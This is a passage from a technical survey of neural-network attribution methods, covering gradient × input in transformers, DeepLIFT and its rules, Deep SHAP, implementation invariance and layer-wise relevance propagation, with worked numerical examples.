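Multiplying the vectors entering this layer by α scales the values by α, but it scales each similarity score by α², because each score is a product of two vectors. If two scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. When α is 0.5, the scores become 0.5 and 0, and the weights become 0.62 and 0.38. The layer's output therefore changes in direction as well as size.

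The smooth activation functions GELU and SiLU multiply x by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on x. SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76, so doubling the input more than doubles the output. At x = 1, gradient × input gives 0.93 instead of 0.73. When x is far from 0, the gate is close to 0 or 1 and the function behaves almost like a ReLU.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) is the most troublesome part. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the vector also doubles σ, so the output hardly changes. This makes LayerNorm nearly homogeneous with k = 0, which the theorem excludes because it would require dividing by zero. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that gradient × input is almost zero for every LayerNorm output.

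They also prove that numerical integration from a zero baseline fails here, because with any fixed number of steps, the computed attribution approaches zero as ε shrinks. If the vector has variance 1 and ε is 0.00001, for example, the output reaches 95% of its final size by α = 0.01. The first of 50 evenly spaced points is at α = 0.02, so the right-endpoint rule gives only about 3% of the total. Even with 1,000 steps, the result is about 16% too low.

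This proof concerns a single LayerNorm. In a complete transformer, a zero image might not produce a zero vector at that layer, because the network adds biases and positional information. Another baseline may also avoid the steep stretch.

Using a different k does not correct for skip connections, because the sum x + LayerNorm(x) adds a term of degree 1 to a term of degree 0, and no single k fits both.

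Mehri and colleagues instead change the backward pass and leave the network's predictions unchanged. The last row of the table concerns SwiGLU, a layer that multiplies the outputs of two branches of the network.

| Part | Effect of multiplying its input by α | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Values scale by α, weights change | Treat the weights as constants |
| GELU, SiLU | The gate changes | Treat the gate as a constant |
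| LayerNorm | Almost none | Treat √(σ² + ε) as a constant |
| SwiGLU | Scales by α² if each branch scales by α | Halve the gradient through each branch |

With these changes, one backward pass gives gradient × input and bias terms that add up exactly to the logit. On seven image models, the average gap was 0.0, compared with 8.3 for ordinary gradient × input and 6.2 for integrated gradients with 50 steps. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. It treats the attention weights, gates and normalisation as constants, and reconstructs the models' output vectors from the input vectors with a relative error of around one part in a million at 32-bit precision.

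These attributions can add up to the exact total and still differ from integrated gradients. For F = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (½, ½). Treating x₂ as a constant gate gives (1, 0), treating x₁ as the gate gives (0, 1), and halving both branches gives (½, ½). All three add up to 1. The result depends on which factor the programmer calls the gate, so the method violates implementation invariance. In attention, a word that matters only because it directs the model's attention to another word gets zero attribution.

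The altered gradients nevertheless did well in deletion tests. Averaged over the seven models, the score of gradient × input rose from 30.7 to 45.1 (higher is better here), compared with 32.1 for integrated gradients and 25.4 for a random order. Integrated gradients was a weak competitor, though, because 50 steps from zero were too few, as its large completeness gap shows. On one model, the best method, an extended form of FullGrad, scored 30% lower without the correction to LayerNorm but only 0.3% lower without the correction to the gates of the activation functions. On a set of medical X-rays, the correction lowered the score of gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6, which contradicts Mehri and colleagues' claim that it improves gradient-based methods universally.

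## How does DeepLIFT distribute differences from a reference, and what does it give up?

Mehri and colleagues changed the backward pass of a transformer so that the attributions from a single gradient × input calculation would add up to the logit. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) had already done something similar for simpler networks. It works with biases, accepts any baseline and needs only one backward pass, but its attributions can depend on how the network is implemented, not only on the function it computes.

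### Multipliers in place of derivatives

Shrikumar and colleagues call the baseline the reference. DeepLIFT works in four steps:

1. Run the baseline through the network and record every unit's activation.
2. Run the actual input through the network and subtract, which gives each unit t a difference Δt.
3. Give each connection between layers a multiplier, which is the contribution of one unit to the next per unit of its own difference.
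4. Chain the multipliers backward from the output, then multiply each feature's result by its difference Δxᵢ.

The contributions C have to satisfy

Σᵢ C(xᵢ → t) = Δt

whenever the units xᵢ together determine t. Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta. If t is the output and the xᵢ are the input features, it is completeness.

The multiplier is m(x → t) = C(x → t)/Δx. It resembles a partial derivative, but for a finite change instead of a tiny one. Multipliers combine across a layer of units yⱼ as derivatives do:

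m(x → t) = Σⱼ m(x → yⱼ) · m(yⱼ → t)

This preserves the total. If the features' contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, and the contributions of the yⱼ to t add up to Δt, then the features' contributions to t also add up to Δt.

DeepLIFT takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many features there are. Images with the same baseline can share the forward pass on that baseline.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

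The Linear rule covers weighted sums, including convolutions. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, so the multiplier of xᵢ is its weight wᵢ. The bias cancels because it is the same in both forward passes. Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that this makes the decomposition exact, since no part of the total goes to the bias.

The Rescale rule covers functions of one number, such as ReLU or the sigmoid. If y = f(z), all of Δy must come from z, so the multiplier is

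m = Δy/Δz = (f(z) − f(z⁰))/(z − z⁰)

where z⁰ is the value at the baseline. When z is very close to z⁰, DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead, to avoid dividing by almost zero.

In the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving from the baseline 0 to the input 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = ½, whereas its derivative at this input is 0. The two linear steps each have a multiplier of −1, so the product of all three multipliers is ½, and multiplying by Δx = 2 gives x the full attribution of 1. For the two-input version at (1, 1), the same calculation gives each input ½.

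Rescale also removes the jump in attribution at a threshold. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10 + ε, the multiplier is ε/(10 + ε), so the attribution to x is ε, whereas gradient × input gives 10 + ε.

For a single unit, Rescale gives exactly the integrated gradients attributions, because both divide Δy in proportion to wᵢΔxᵢ. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) has a theorem to this effect for each layer and therefore describes Rescale as integrated gradients applied layer by layer. Both methods are also linear in the units' outputs, so they can differ only when nonlinear layers are stacked, and they agree exactly on any network with one hidden layer of such units and a linear output. For example, both give (1½, 1½) at (3, 1) for the earlier function ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1).

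DeepLIFT's attributions, like those of other methods with a sum constraint, depend on which output is explained. Suppose the output is sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) and the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (100, 0), x₁ gets about 0.5. At (100, 100), each feature gets only 0.25, although x₁ raises the logit by 100 in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend attributing the logit. For softmax classifiers, they also subtract each feature's mean contribution across all classes, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

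### RevealCancel

Rescale matches integrated gradients on one hidden layer, so it shares the problem of giving one input all the credit for min(x₁, x₂). This function equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the ReLU's input goes from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0. Its multiplier is therefore 0, so x₁ gets the whole output of 1 and x₂ gets nothing.

The ReLU's output stays at 0 because x₂ cancels x₁. Without x₂, it would have risen to 1. The RevealCancel rule takes this into account by treating upward and downward contributions separately. Let P be the sum of the positive contributions to z and N the sum of the negative ones. Then

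Δy⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + P) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + N + P) − f(z⁰ + N)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + N) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + P + N) − f(z⁰ + P)]

The first line averages the effect of adding P before N and after N, and the second does the same for N. These averages are the Shapley values of a game with players P and N. The multipliers are Δy⁺/P and Δy⁻/N.

In the example, P = 1 and N = −3. Adding P first raises the ReLU's output by 1, and adding it second has no effect, so Δy⁺ = ½. Likewise Δy⁻ = −½. The output subtracts the ReLU, so x₁ gets 1 − ½ = ½ and x₂ gets ½, the same as the Shapley value. (The ReLU's total difference is zero here, so the Linear rule needs a special case that still passes the two halves on.)

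In general, RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley value, because it groups all the positive contributions together. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, ½), both contributions are positive, so the rule splits the output of ½ in proportion to them, into ⅓ and ⅙. The Shapley value gives each feature ¼, since the output stays at 0 unless both are present.

Separating positive and negative contributions can also amplify noise. Suppose z⁰ = −2, P = 3 and N = −3, so the ReLU is off at both the baseline and the input. Rescale passes nothing back. RevealCancel passes back ½ and −½, because P alone would have turned the unit on. If P and N are noise that the threshold is meant to suppress, Rescale gives the better answer.

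### The tests on digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using a black baseline and a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy. For each image, they chose another digit as the target. An 8, for example, can become a 3 if some of its strokes are erased. They scored every pixel by its attribution for the true digit minus its attribution for the target, erased up to 157 of the highest-scoring pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the target.

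When pixels were erased from MNIST images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the log-odds most, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and no better with ten steps than with five. Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and thresholds rarely cause errors on MNIST. The test may favour RevealCancel because erasing a pixel returns it to the baseline, and RevealCancel estimates the effect of adding contributions to the baseline in different orders.

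The second test used simulated DNA. The proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to short patterns of letters called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters, inserted up to three copies of a motif, and trained a network on three tasks: detecting both motifs together, detecting GATA1's motif, and detecting TAL1's. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter had neither, and the rest had only one. The baseline gave each position the average frequencies of the four letters.

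A good method should score TAL1 motifs high in the TAL1 task and low in the GATA1 task, and stronger matches should score higher. Gradient × input scores jumped at a certain match strength and barely differed among stronger matches, which is another instance of the threshold problem. Scores from integrated gradients and all versions of DeepLIFT rose more gradually.

Integrated gradients, gradient × input and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less in the task that required both motifs. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this. One would expect RevealCancel to help here, because each motif is useless without the other, which makes the task resemble min(x₁, x₂). But using it on every layer added noise, and the best version kept Rescale on the convolutional layers.

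These results are good evidence for RevealCancel where features depend on one another, but weaker evidence that DeepLIFT is better than integrated gradients in general, because Rescale failed in the same ways as integrated gradients on the DNA task. The best combination of rules also differed between the two datasets, so a user has to choose which rules to combine.

### From DeepLIFT to Deep SHAP

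Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, interpret DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values. Their version, SHAP, treats features not yet in the group as unknown and averages the model's output over their possible values. If the features are independent and the model is linear, this average equals the output with the unknown features set to their means, so DeepLIFT with the mean input as its baseline gives the SHAP values. Deep networks aren't linear, so for them the result is an approximation.

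Deep SHAP computes exact Shapley values for each small component of the network, then chains the resulting multipliers backward as DeepLIFT does. These values are easy to compute for linear layers, functions of one number and maxima. For the first two, they are what DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules already give, so only the treatment of maxima is new.

The first version of DeepLIFT, described in *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), gave all the credit for a maximum to the largest input. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people how to divide $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The group had earned one dollar for each correct answer of its best member. The 2016 rule would give the first man the whole $5. The Shapley value gives the men $3, $2 and $0, because either of the first two could have secured $4 alone, so they split that amount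 equally and the first man gets the remaining dollar. The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with DeepLIFT. This shows what people think is fair, which may differ from what explains a network.

Lundberg and Lee also repeated the digit-erasing test and found that the version of DeepLIFT closer to Shapley values did better than the original, but they used only 20 images.

Exact Shapley values for the components do not guarantee exact Shapley values for the network. If a programmer writes min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Deep SHAP uses Rescale and gives (1, 0) at (1, 3) instead of the Shapley values (½, ½). The grouping of operations also affects the result. When three features all equal 2, max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃) gives (½, ½, 1) and max(x₁, max(x₂, x₃)) gives (1, ½, ½), although the Shapley value is ⅔ for each feature.

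### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues use a pair of small networks to show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They have the same output for every input. If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. If x₁ is less than 1, neither expression is positive, so both outputs are 0. At (3, 1), both outputs are 1.

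The table applies the Rescale rule with a baseline of (0, 0). Arrows show the change from the baseline to the input.

| Step | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Inner ReLU for x₁ | 0 → 3, multiplier 1 | 0 → 2, multiplier ⅔ |
| Inner ReLU for x₂ | 0 → 1, multiplier 1 | 0 → 1, multiplier 1 |
| Number entering the outer ReLU | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Outer ReLU | 0 → 1, multiplier ½ | 0 → 1, multiplier 1 |
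| Share of x₁ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
| Share of x₂ | −1 × 1 × ½ = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. Along the line (3α, α), the output of each is 0 until α = ½, and after that the gradient is (1, −1).

Layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same two results as DeepLIFT if its rule leaves out the biases. If the rule includes them, it reduces to gradient × input on ReLU networks, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016, and gives (3, −1) for both. These shares add up to 2 instead of 1 because the bias receives the remaining −1.

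RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, which matches the Shapley values. But it is not implementation invariant in general, because it gives the same two conflicting results as Deep SHAP when the nested maxima above are written with ReLUs.

Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation invariant, which this example contradicts.

### Why finite slopes do not chain

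Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule not holding for finite differences. However, the inequality they give to show this is wrong. It concerns a chain with one number at each stage, where Δh cancels and (Δh/Δx) · (Δf/Δh) always equals Δf/Δx. The problem arises only when a unit combines several inputs and the method has to divide the unit's difference among them.

The problem appears in network g, where the inner ReLU for x₁ turns on at α = ⅓ as the input moves along the straight line. The outer ReLU's input falls from 0 to −⅓, then rises to 1, crossing zero at α = ½. A change in x₁ affects the output only while both ReLUs are on, which is the second half of the path, so the output's average slope with respect to x₁ is ½.

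DeepLIFT uses only the endpoints. It gives the inner ReLU a slope of ⅔ and the outer ReLU a slope of 1, because the outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1. Multiplying these slopes gives ⅔, but the correct average along the path is ½. In network f, the inner ReLU is on along the whole path, so multiplying the slopes happens to give the correct average.

DeepLIFT in effect integrates each layer along a straight line between that layer's activations for the reference and for the input. The actual activations follow a bent path when the input moves in a straight line, but DeepLIFT never computes the points in between. Skipping them makes it fast, but also makes its result depend on how the network is divided into layers.

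Products cause a similar problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives an example with x₁x₂x₃ = 24, using a relevance rule that splits credit equally at each multiplication. The shares are (6, 6, 12) if x₁x₂ is computed first and (12, 6, 6) if x₂x₃ is computed first. The product rule from the 2016 version of DeepLIFT gives the same shares with a baseline of zero. The shares differ even if the three factors are equal, so the rule also breaks symmetry preservation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) likewise warns that DeepLIFT can give redundant features unequal credit, because its multipliers depend on the weights and routes that connect each feature to the output.

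### Should the implementation matter?

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions should not depend on how a network implements its function, because training can end at different weights that compute the same function. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) also defends this axiom, called implementation invariance, because attributions that violate it may reflect unimportant details of the model's structure instead of its decisions.

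The opposing view is that the network's structure is part of what needs explaining. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes propagation methods as explaining how messages pass through a network, which naturally depends on its structure. Networks f and g do work differently. In g, the threshold of 1 applies to x₁ alone, before x₂ has any effect, so DeepLIFT subtracts it from x₁'s attribution, leaving 3 − 1 = 2. In f, the threshold applies to the difference between x₁ and x₂. Someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output might well want to see this difference in the attributions.

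But input attributions are a poor way to show a network's internal mechanism. A reader who sees (2, −1) cannot tell whether x₁ got 2 because of the function or because of where the programmer put the threshold. Conductance gives the contributions of hidden units directly, so a developer can study the mechanism without changing the input attributions. The case for implementation invariance is stronger when the goal is to explain how the output depends on the inputs.

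Even defenders of propagation methods do not want attributions to depend on every implementation detail. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* recommends canonization, which means rewriting a network in a standard form before explaining it, for example by merging batch normalisation into the adjacent convolution. Rescale does not need this merging, because the multipliers of consecutive linear layers combine exactly. Merging linear layers would not turn f into g either, because they differ in whether a ReLU comes before or after a threshold. Canonization therefore removes only some of the dependence on implementation.

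### How closely DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients

Ancona and colleagues showed that Rescale is an ordinary backward pass in which the finite slope Δy/Δz replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity, so a programmer can implement it by overriding those derivatives. They tested it on image networks, including Inception V3, and on text. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of features, summed the attributions in each set, and correlated the sums with the changes in output from setting those features to zero.

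They report a "very high correlation" between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients and conclude that DeepLIFT is usually a good, faster approximation, especially for simple models. The evidence is partly indirect, because two methods can predict changes in output equally well and still attribute them differently to the inputs.

The agreement did not hold for an LSTM that classified film reviews. LSTMs multiply signals together, and the formulation Ancona and colleagues tested has no rule for products. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, that formulation gives each feature 1, for a total of 2, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives (¾, ¼). The 2016 product rule would make the attributions sum to the output by giving each feature ½, but this still differs from the integrated gradients result.

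Sarpong and Commey say that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same attributions for small differences from the baseline, in networks made only of linear layers and monotone functions of one number. This result has little practical use, because both methods reduce to the gradient times the difference when the difference is small, and a photograph is usually far from its baseline.

More recent results are less favourable to DeepLIFT. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared text classifiers on four datasets and found that DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, a sampling method related to expected gradients, consistently did worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes when the highest-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how well those words alone preserve it. Both methods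 took about 10% as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps. This speedup is much smaller than expected from the number of gradient evaluations, possibly because of batching and fixed overheads.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compares DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP on recordings of sleeping patients. The two methods ranked the recording channels almost identically over the whole dataset but agreed less on individual stretches of time. DeepLIFT ranked the pulse channel second in importance, yet the two methods' attributions over time matched worse for that channel than for any other. Methods that agree on an overall ranking can therefore still disagree on a single prediction, which is what a doctor would look at.

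### Where researchers still use it

The sleep researchers chose DeepLIFT for a study with users, citing its clear explanations and its agreement with GradientSHAP. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses DeepLIFT as an alternative to integrated gradients that needs less computation. It explains image classifiers in terms of concepts, which are patterns the network detects in a late layer. The network's last layer is linear, so each concept's score is easy to separate before the backward pass carries it to the pixels.

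One of DeepLIFT's first applications was genomics, where networks usually represent each DNA letter as four numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0. Adding a constant to all four weights at a position and subtracting it from the bias doesn't change the output for any real sequence, but it does change the attributions from an all-zero baseline. To fix this, Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016 shifted the weights so that they average zero. Integrated gradients has the same problem, because the two versions of the network differ on the all-zero input, which is not a real sequence. If the baseline is the letter frequencies, as in the 2017 test, the four numbers add up to 1 in both the baseline and the input, so the constant cancels from the total attribution at each position.

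Researchers have applied DeepLIFT to patches of colon cancer slides, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that nobody has standardised it for clinical use. The review recommends trying several baselines, comparing the results with integrated gradients or with the effect of covering parts of the image, and checking whether the highlighted structures match known features of the tissue. The comparison with integrated gradients could also reveal attributions that depend on how the network is implemented.

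## How does layer-wise relevance propagation conserve the output score, and does it hold in transformers?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the output score itself back through the network, whereas DeepLIFT sends back differences from a baseline. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that feed it, and the amounts that arrive at the inputs are the attributions. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method and called these amounts relevance. Their main requirement is that the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer:

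F(x) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (last hidden layer) = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ (inputs)

This is conservation, and it holds if every unit passes on exactly what it receives.

Conservation does not determine how each unit divides its relevance. Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves the total but misleads because it divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a score of 1, their shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the input that lowered the score gets credit for raising it. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and the attributions depend heavily on which rule is used.

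### Conservation and completeness

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′), while conservation requires them to add up to F(x). The two totals are equal only if the output at the baseline, F(x′), is zero. For F(x) = x + 10 at x = 2, completeness with a baseline of 0 gives x an attribution of 2. Conservation requires a total of 12, and the other 10 usually stays with the bias. Bach and colleagues also allow it to be spread over the inputs, but then a feature with a weight of zero gets a share, which violates the dummy axiom.

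Bach and colleagues consider it an advantage that LRP needs no second input for comparison. But they measure the score from zero, which they treat as the point where the classifier is undecided, and for probabilities they subtract 0.5. This makes sense for a classifier with one yes-or-no output, but in a softmax classifier, adding 100 to every logit adds 100 to the total that LRP distributes without changing any of the probabilities.

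### The rules on a small network

Let zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ be the contribution of unit i to unit j, and let zⱼ be the sum of these contributions plus the bias bⱼ. The superscript + keeps only positive values, and − keeps only the magnitudes of negative values.

| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ that unit i receives |
|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ |
| ε | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) |
| γ | xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) |
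| αβ, with α − β = 1 | α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ |

In the αβ rule, zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions, including the bias. The table follows *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which derives several propagation rules from a two-player game. Bach and colleagues write the αβ rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign to the one in the table. They use α = β = ½ as an example, which in their notation gives positive relevance to inputs that contribute negatively to a unit.

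Consider a network without biases at the input x = (1, 2):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) = 1

F = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

The relevances of h₁ and h₂ are their contributions to the output, 3 and 2. The inputs contribute 1 and 2 to h₁, and 3 and −2 to h₂. Under the basic rule, h₁ passes on 1 and 2. The fractions for h₂ are 3/1 and −2/1, so its relevance of 2 splits into 6 and −4. The attributions are (7, −2), which add up to 5. The next table applies each rule to the hidden layer and keeps the basic rule at the output.

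| Rule | From h₁ | From h₂ | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (1, 2) | (6, −4) | (7, −2) | 5 |
| ε = 0.5 | (0.86, 1.71) | (4, −2.67) | (4.86, −0.95) | 3.90 |
| γ = 0.25 | (1, 2) | (4.29, −2.29) | (5.29, −0.29) | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | (2, 4) | (4, −2) | (6, 2) | 8 |
| Positive-only | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) | 5 |

The ε rule loses 1.10 of the relevance because ε makes each denominator larger than the sum of the contributions, but it protects against very large fractions. If x₂ rises to 2.99, h₂ falls to 0.01 and adds only 0.02 to the output. The basic rule still passes 6 and −5.98 back from h₂, and both amounts vanish once x₂ reaches 3. With ε = 0.5, the amounts are only about 0.12 and −0.12, so they change little when the unit switches off.

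The αβ rule, which Bach and colleagues describe as a way to stabilise the method without leaking relevance, raises the total to 8. It conserves relevance at a unit only if that unit has both positive and negative contributions. h₁ has no negative ones, so the rule doubles its relevance and subtracts nothing.

The positive-only rule conserves the total but gives x₂ a share of 2, although setting x₂ to zero would raise the output from 5 to 7. The basic rule gives x₂ a share of −2, which at least has the right sign. The γ rule lies between the two, matching the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaching the positive-only rule when γ is very large. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) use γ = 0.25 and say that raising γ reduces noise but biases the map towards positive evidence.

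### When the basic rule is gradient × input

The result (7, −2) is also what gradient × input gives, since the gradient at (1, 2) is (7, −1). The two methods agree on any ReLU network if the basic rule applies at every layer and the biases keep their relevance. To see why, suppose the relevance of each unit j in some layer equals its activation times its derivative:

Rⱼ = hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ

Under the basic rule, the relevance of unit j equals hⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ, its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This is true at the output, where the derivative is 1. If it is true in one layer, it is also true in the layer below. When unit j is on, hⱼ equals zⱼ, which cancels the denominator in the basic rule, so unit i in the layer below receives xᵢwᵢⱼ · ∂F/∂hⱼ from it. When unit j is off, it passes on no relevance. By the chain rule, summing over the units j gives xᵢ ·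 ∂F/∂xᵢ, so the same equation holds for unit i and eventually for the inputs.

The worked network has no biases and is therefore homogeneous, so (7, −2) is also its integrated gradients attribution from a zero baseline.

With other activation functions, gradient × input and the basic LRP rule give different results. For a single unit tanh(x) at x = 3, the output is 0.995. Gradient × input gives x 0.03 because the function has saturated, while the basic rule gives it the whole 0.995. LRP doesn't use the slope of the activation function, so Bach and colleagues can apply it even to functions that aren't continuous.

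Biases take part of the relevance. Under the basic rule, a unit passes on only

Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

and the bias absorbs the rest. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the output bias absorbs the entire score of 1 and x gets nothing. All the relevance is accounted for, yet the only feature in the model has no credit, so conservation does not protect against saturation.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

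The rules so far may seem arbitrary. Deep Taylor decomposition tries to derive them from Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point x₀ using its slopes there. If F(x₀) = 0, then

F(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x₀) · (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)

and each term can serve as a feature's attribution. The hard part is finding a good x₀ for a whole network. Bach and colleagues warn that a search near a photograph can end at an image that looks just like it, while a straight line towards an example of another class leads away from realistic images. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces this one difficult expansion with many easy ones, one for each unit.

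The unit h₂ = 3x₁ − x₂ has an activation of 1 at (1, 2). It reaches zero at many points, and each gives a different split of that activation between x₁ and x₂.

| Point where h₂ = 0 | How to reach it from (1, 2) | Split of h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Shrink both inputs to zero | (3, −2) |
| (⅔, 2) | Lower only the input with a positive weight | (1, 0) |
| (0.7, 2.1) | Take the shortest route | (0.9, 0.1) |

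The first row is the basic rule and the second is the positive-only rule. Choosing a rule therefore amounts to choosing a baseline for every unit, so LRP moves the baseline problem inside the network, where it is harder to see. Nishankar and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues which found that the baselines behind existing rules ignore either the network's weights or the particular input.

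Deep Taylor decomposition partly justifies the rules. It treats a unit's relevance as a fixed multiple of its activation, which is true of h₂, whose relevance is always 2h₂. In a deeper network, the multiple changes with the input, so the chained expansions are not an expansion of the whole network. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, the framework also justifies only the positive-only rule and leaves the general αβ rule as an open problem.

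### Do the later layers matter?

Sixt and colleagues argued in 2020 that some propagation rules produce attributions that hardly depend on the network's later layers. A classifier distinguishes between classes in those layers, so such attributions would not explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

The positive-only rule shows how this can happen. Without biases, the fractions that each unit passes on are never negative and add up to 1, like the probabilities in a random walk. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. If all the relevance starts in the left unit, then after five layers 50.5% is in the left unit and 49.5% in the right. If it all starts in the right unit, the percentages are reversed. The inputs receive almost the same attributions either way, so the maps for "cat" and "dog"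 would be nearly identical. The basic rule doesn't necessarily average relevance this way, because its fractions can be negative or greater than 1, as they are for h₂.

One reply is that few people use a single rule throughout. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the ε rule with ε = 1 to the final classification layer and the αβ rule to the convolutional layers. The ε rule keeps the relevance for different classes distinct at the start of the backward pass. But if the lower layers use the positive-only rule, relevance is still averaged in the same way as it passes back to the pixels.

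*Playing the Network Backward* offers a partial defence. It replaces the trained weights with random ones layer by layer and measures how much the routes taken by relevance change, as well as the final map. The routes of the trained and randomised networks differed clearly even where their maps looked alike, so the backward calculation does respond to the weights. But a doctor looking at a heatmap doesn't see the routes, so for most users this result supports the criticism. Nishankar and colleagues report that their maps change when they randomise the weights, which suggests that the problem depends on the rule and the architecture.

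### Why transformers break conservation

The simple argument that the basic rule conserves relevance assumes that each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a function to each sum separately. Transformers also multiply activations together and divide by quantities computed from the input.

If F = ab, gradient × input assigns the full product to each factor. At a = 2 and b = 3, each factor gets 6, so the shares add up to 12, twice the output. Attention contains two such products. The network multiplies query vectors by key vectors to get similarity scores, then multiplies the resulting attention weights by the value vectors.

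The softmax between these products tends to lose relevance. If two similarity scores are both 0, both attention weights are ½, but zero times any gradient is zero, so no relevance passes back through the scores. Equal weights are the softmax's default output, and no input is responsible for them.

Layer normalisation loses almost all relevance, because doubling its input hardly changes its output. Nishankar and colleagues found that a single normalisation layer without its own propagation rule can reduce a token's total relevance to exactly zero without any error message.

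Relevance can also be lost through positional embeddings. Many transformers add a position vector to each token vector before the first layer, so a map that shows only the token's part leaves out the position's relevance. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that the positional part made up 16.75% of total relevance in the tiny version of DeiT, a family of image transformers, 22.39% in the small version and 9.22% in the base version.

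### Holding attention constant, or splitting it

In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights and the layer normalisation statistics as constants in the backward pass. Mehri and colleagues later made both changes, among others. Ali and colleagues' method, known as CP-LRP in other papers, gives queries and keys no relevance.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. At each product, it gives half the relevance to each factor. For the softmax, it uses a Taylor expansion. If Zᵢ are the similarity scores and Aᵢ the attention weights, score i receives

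Zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ))

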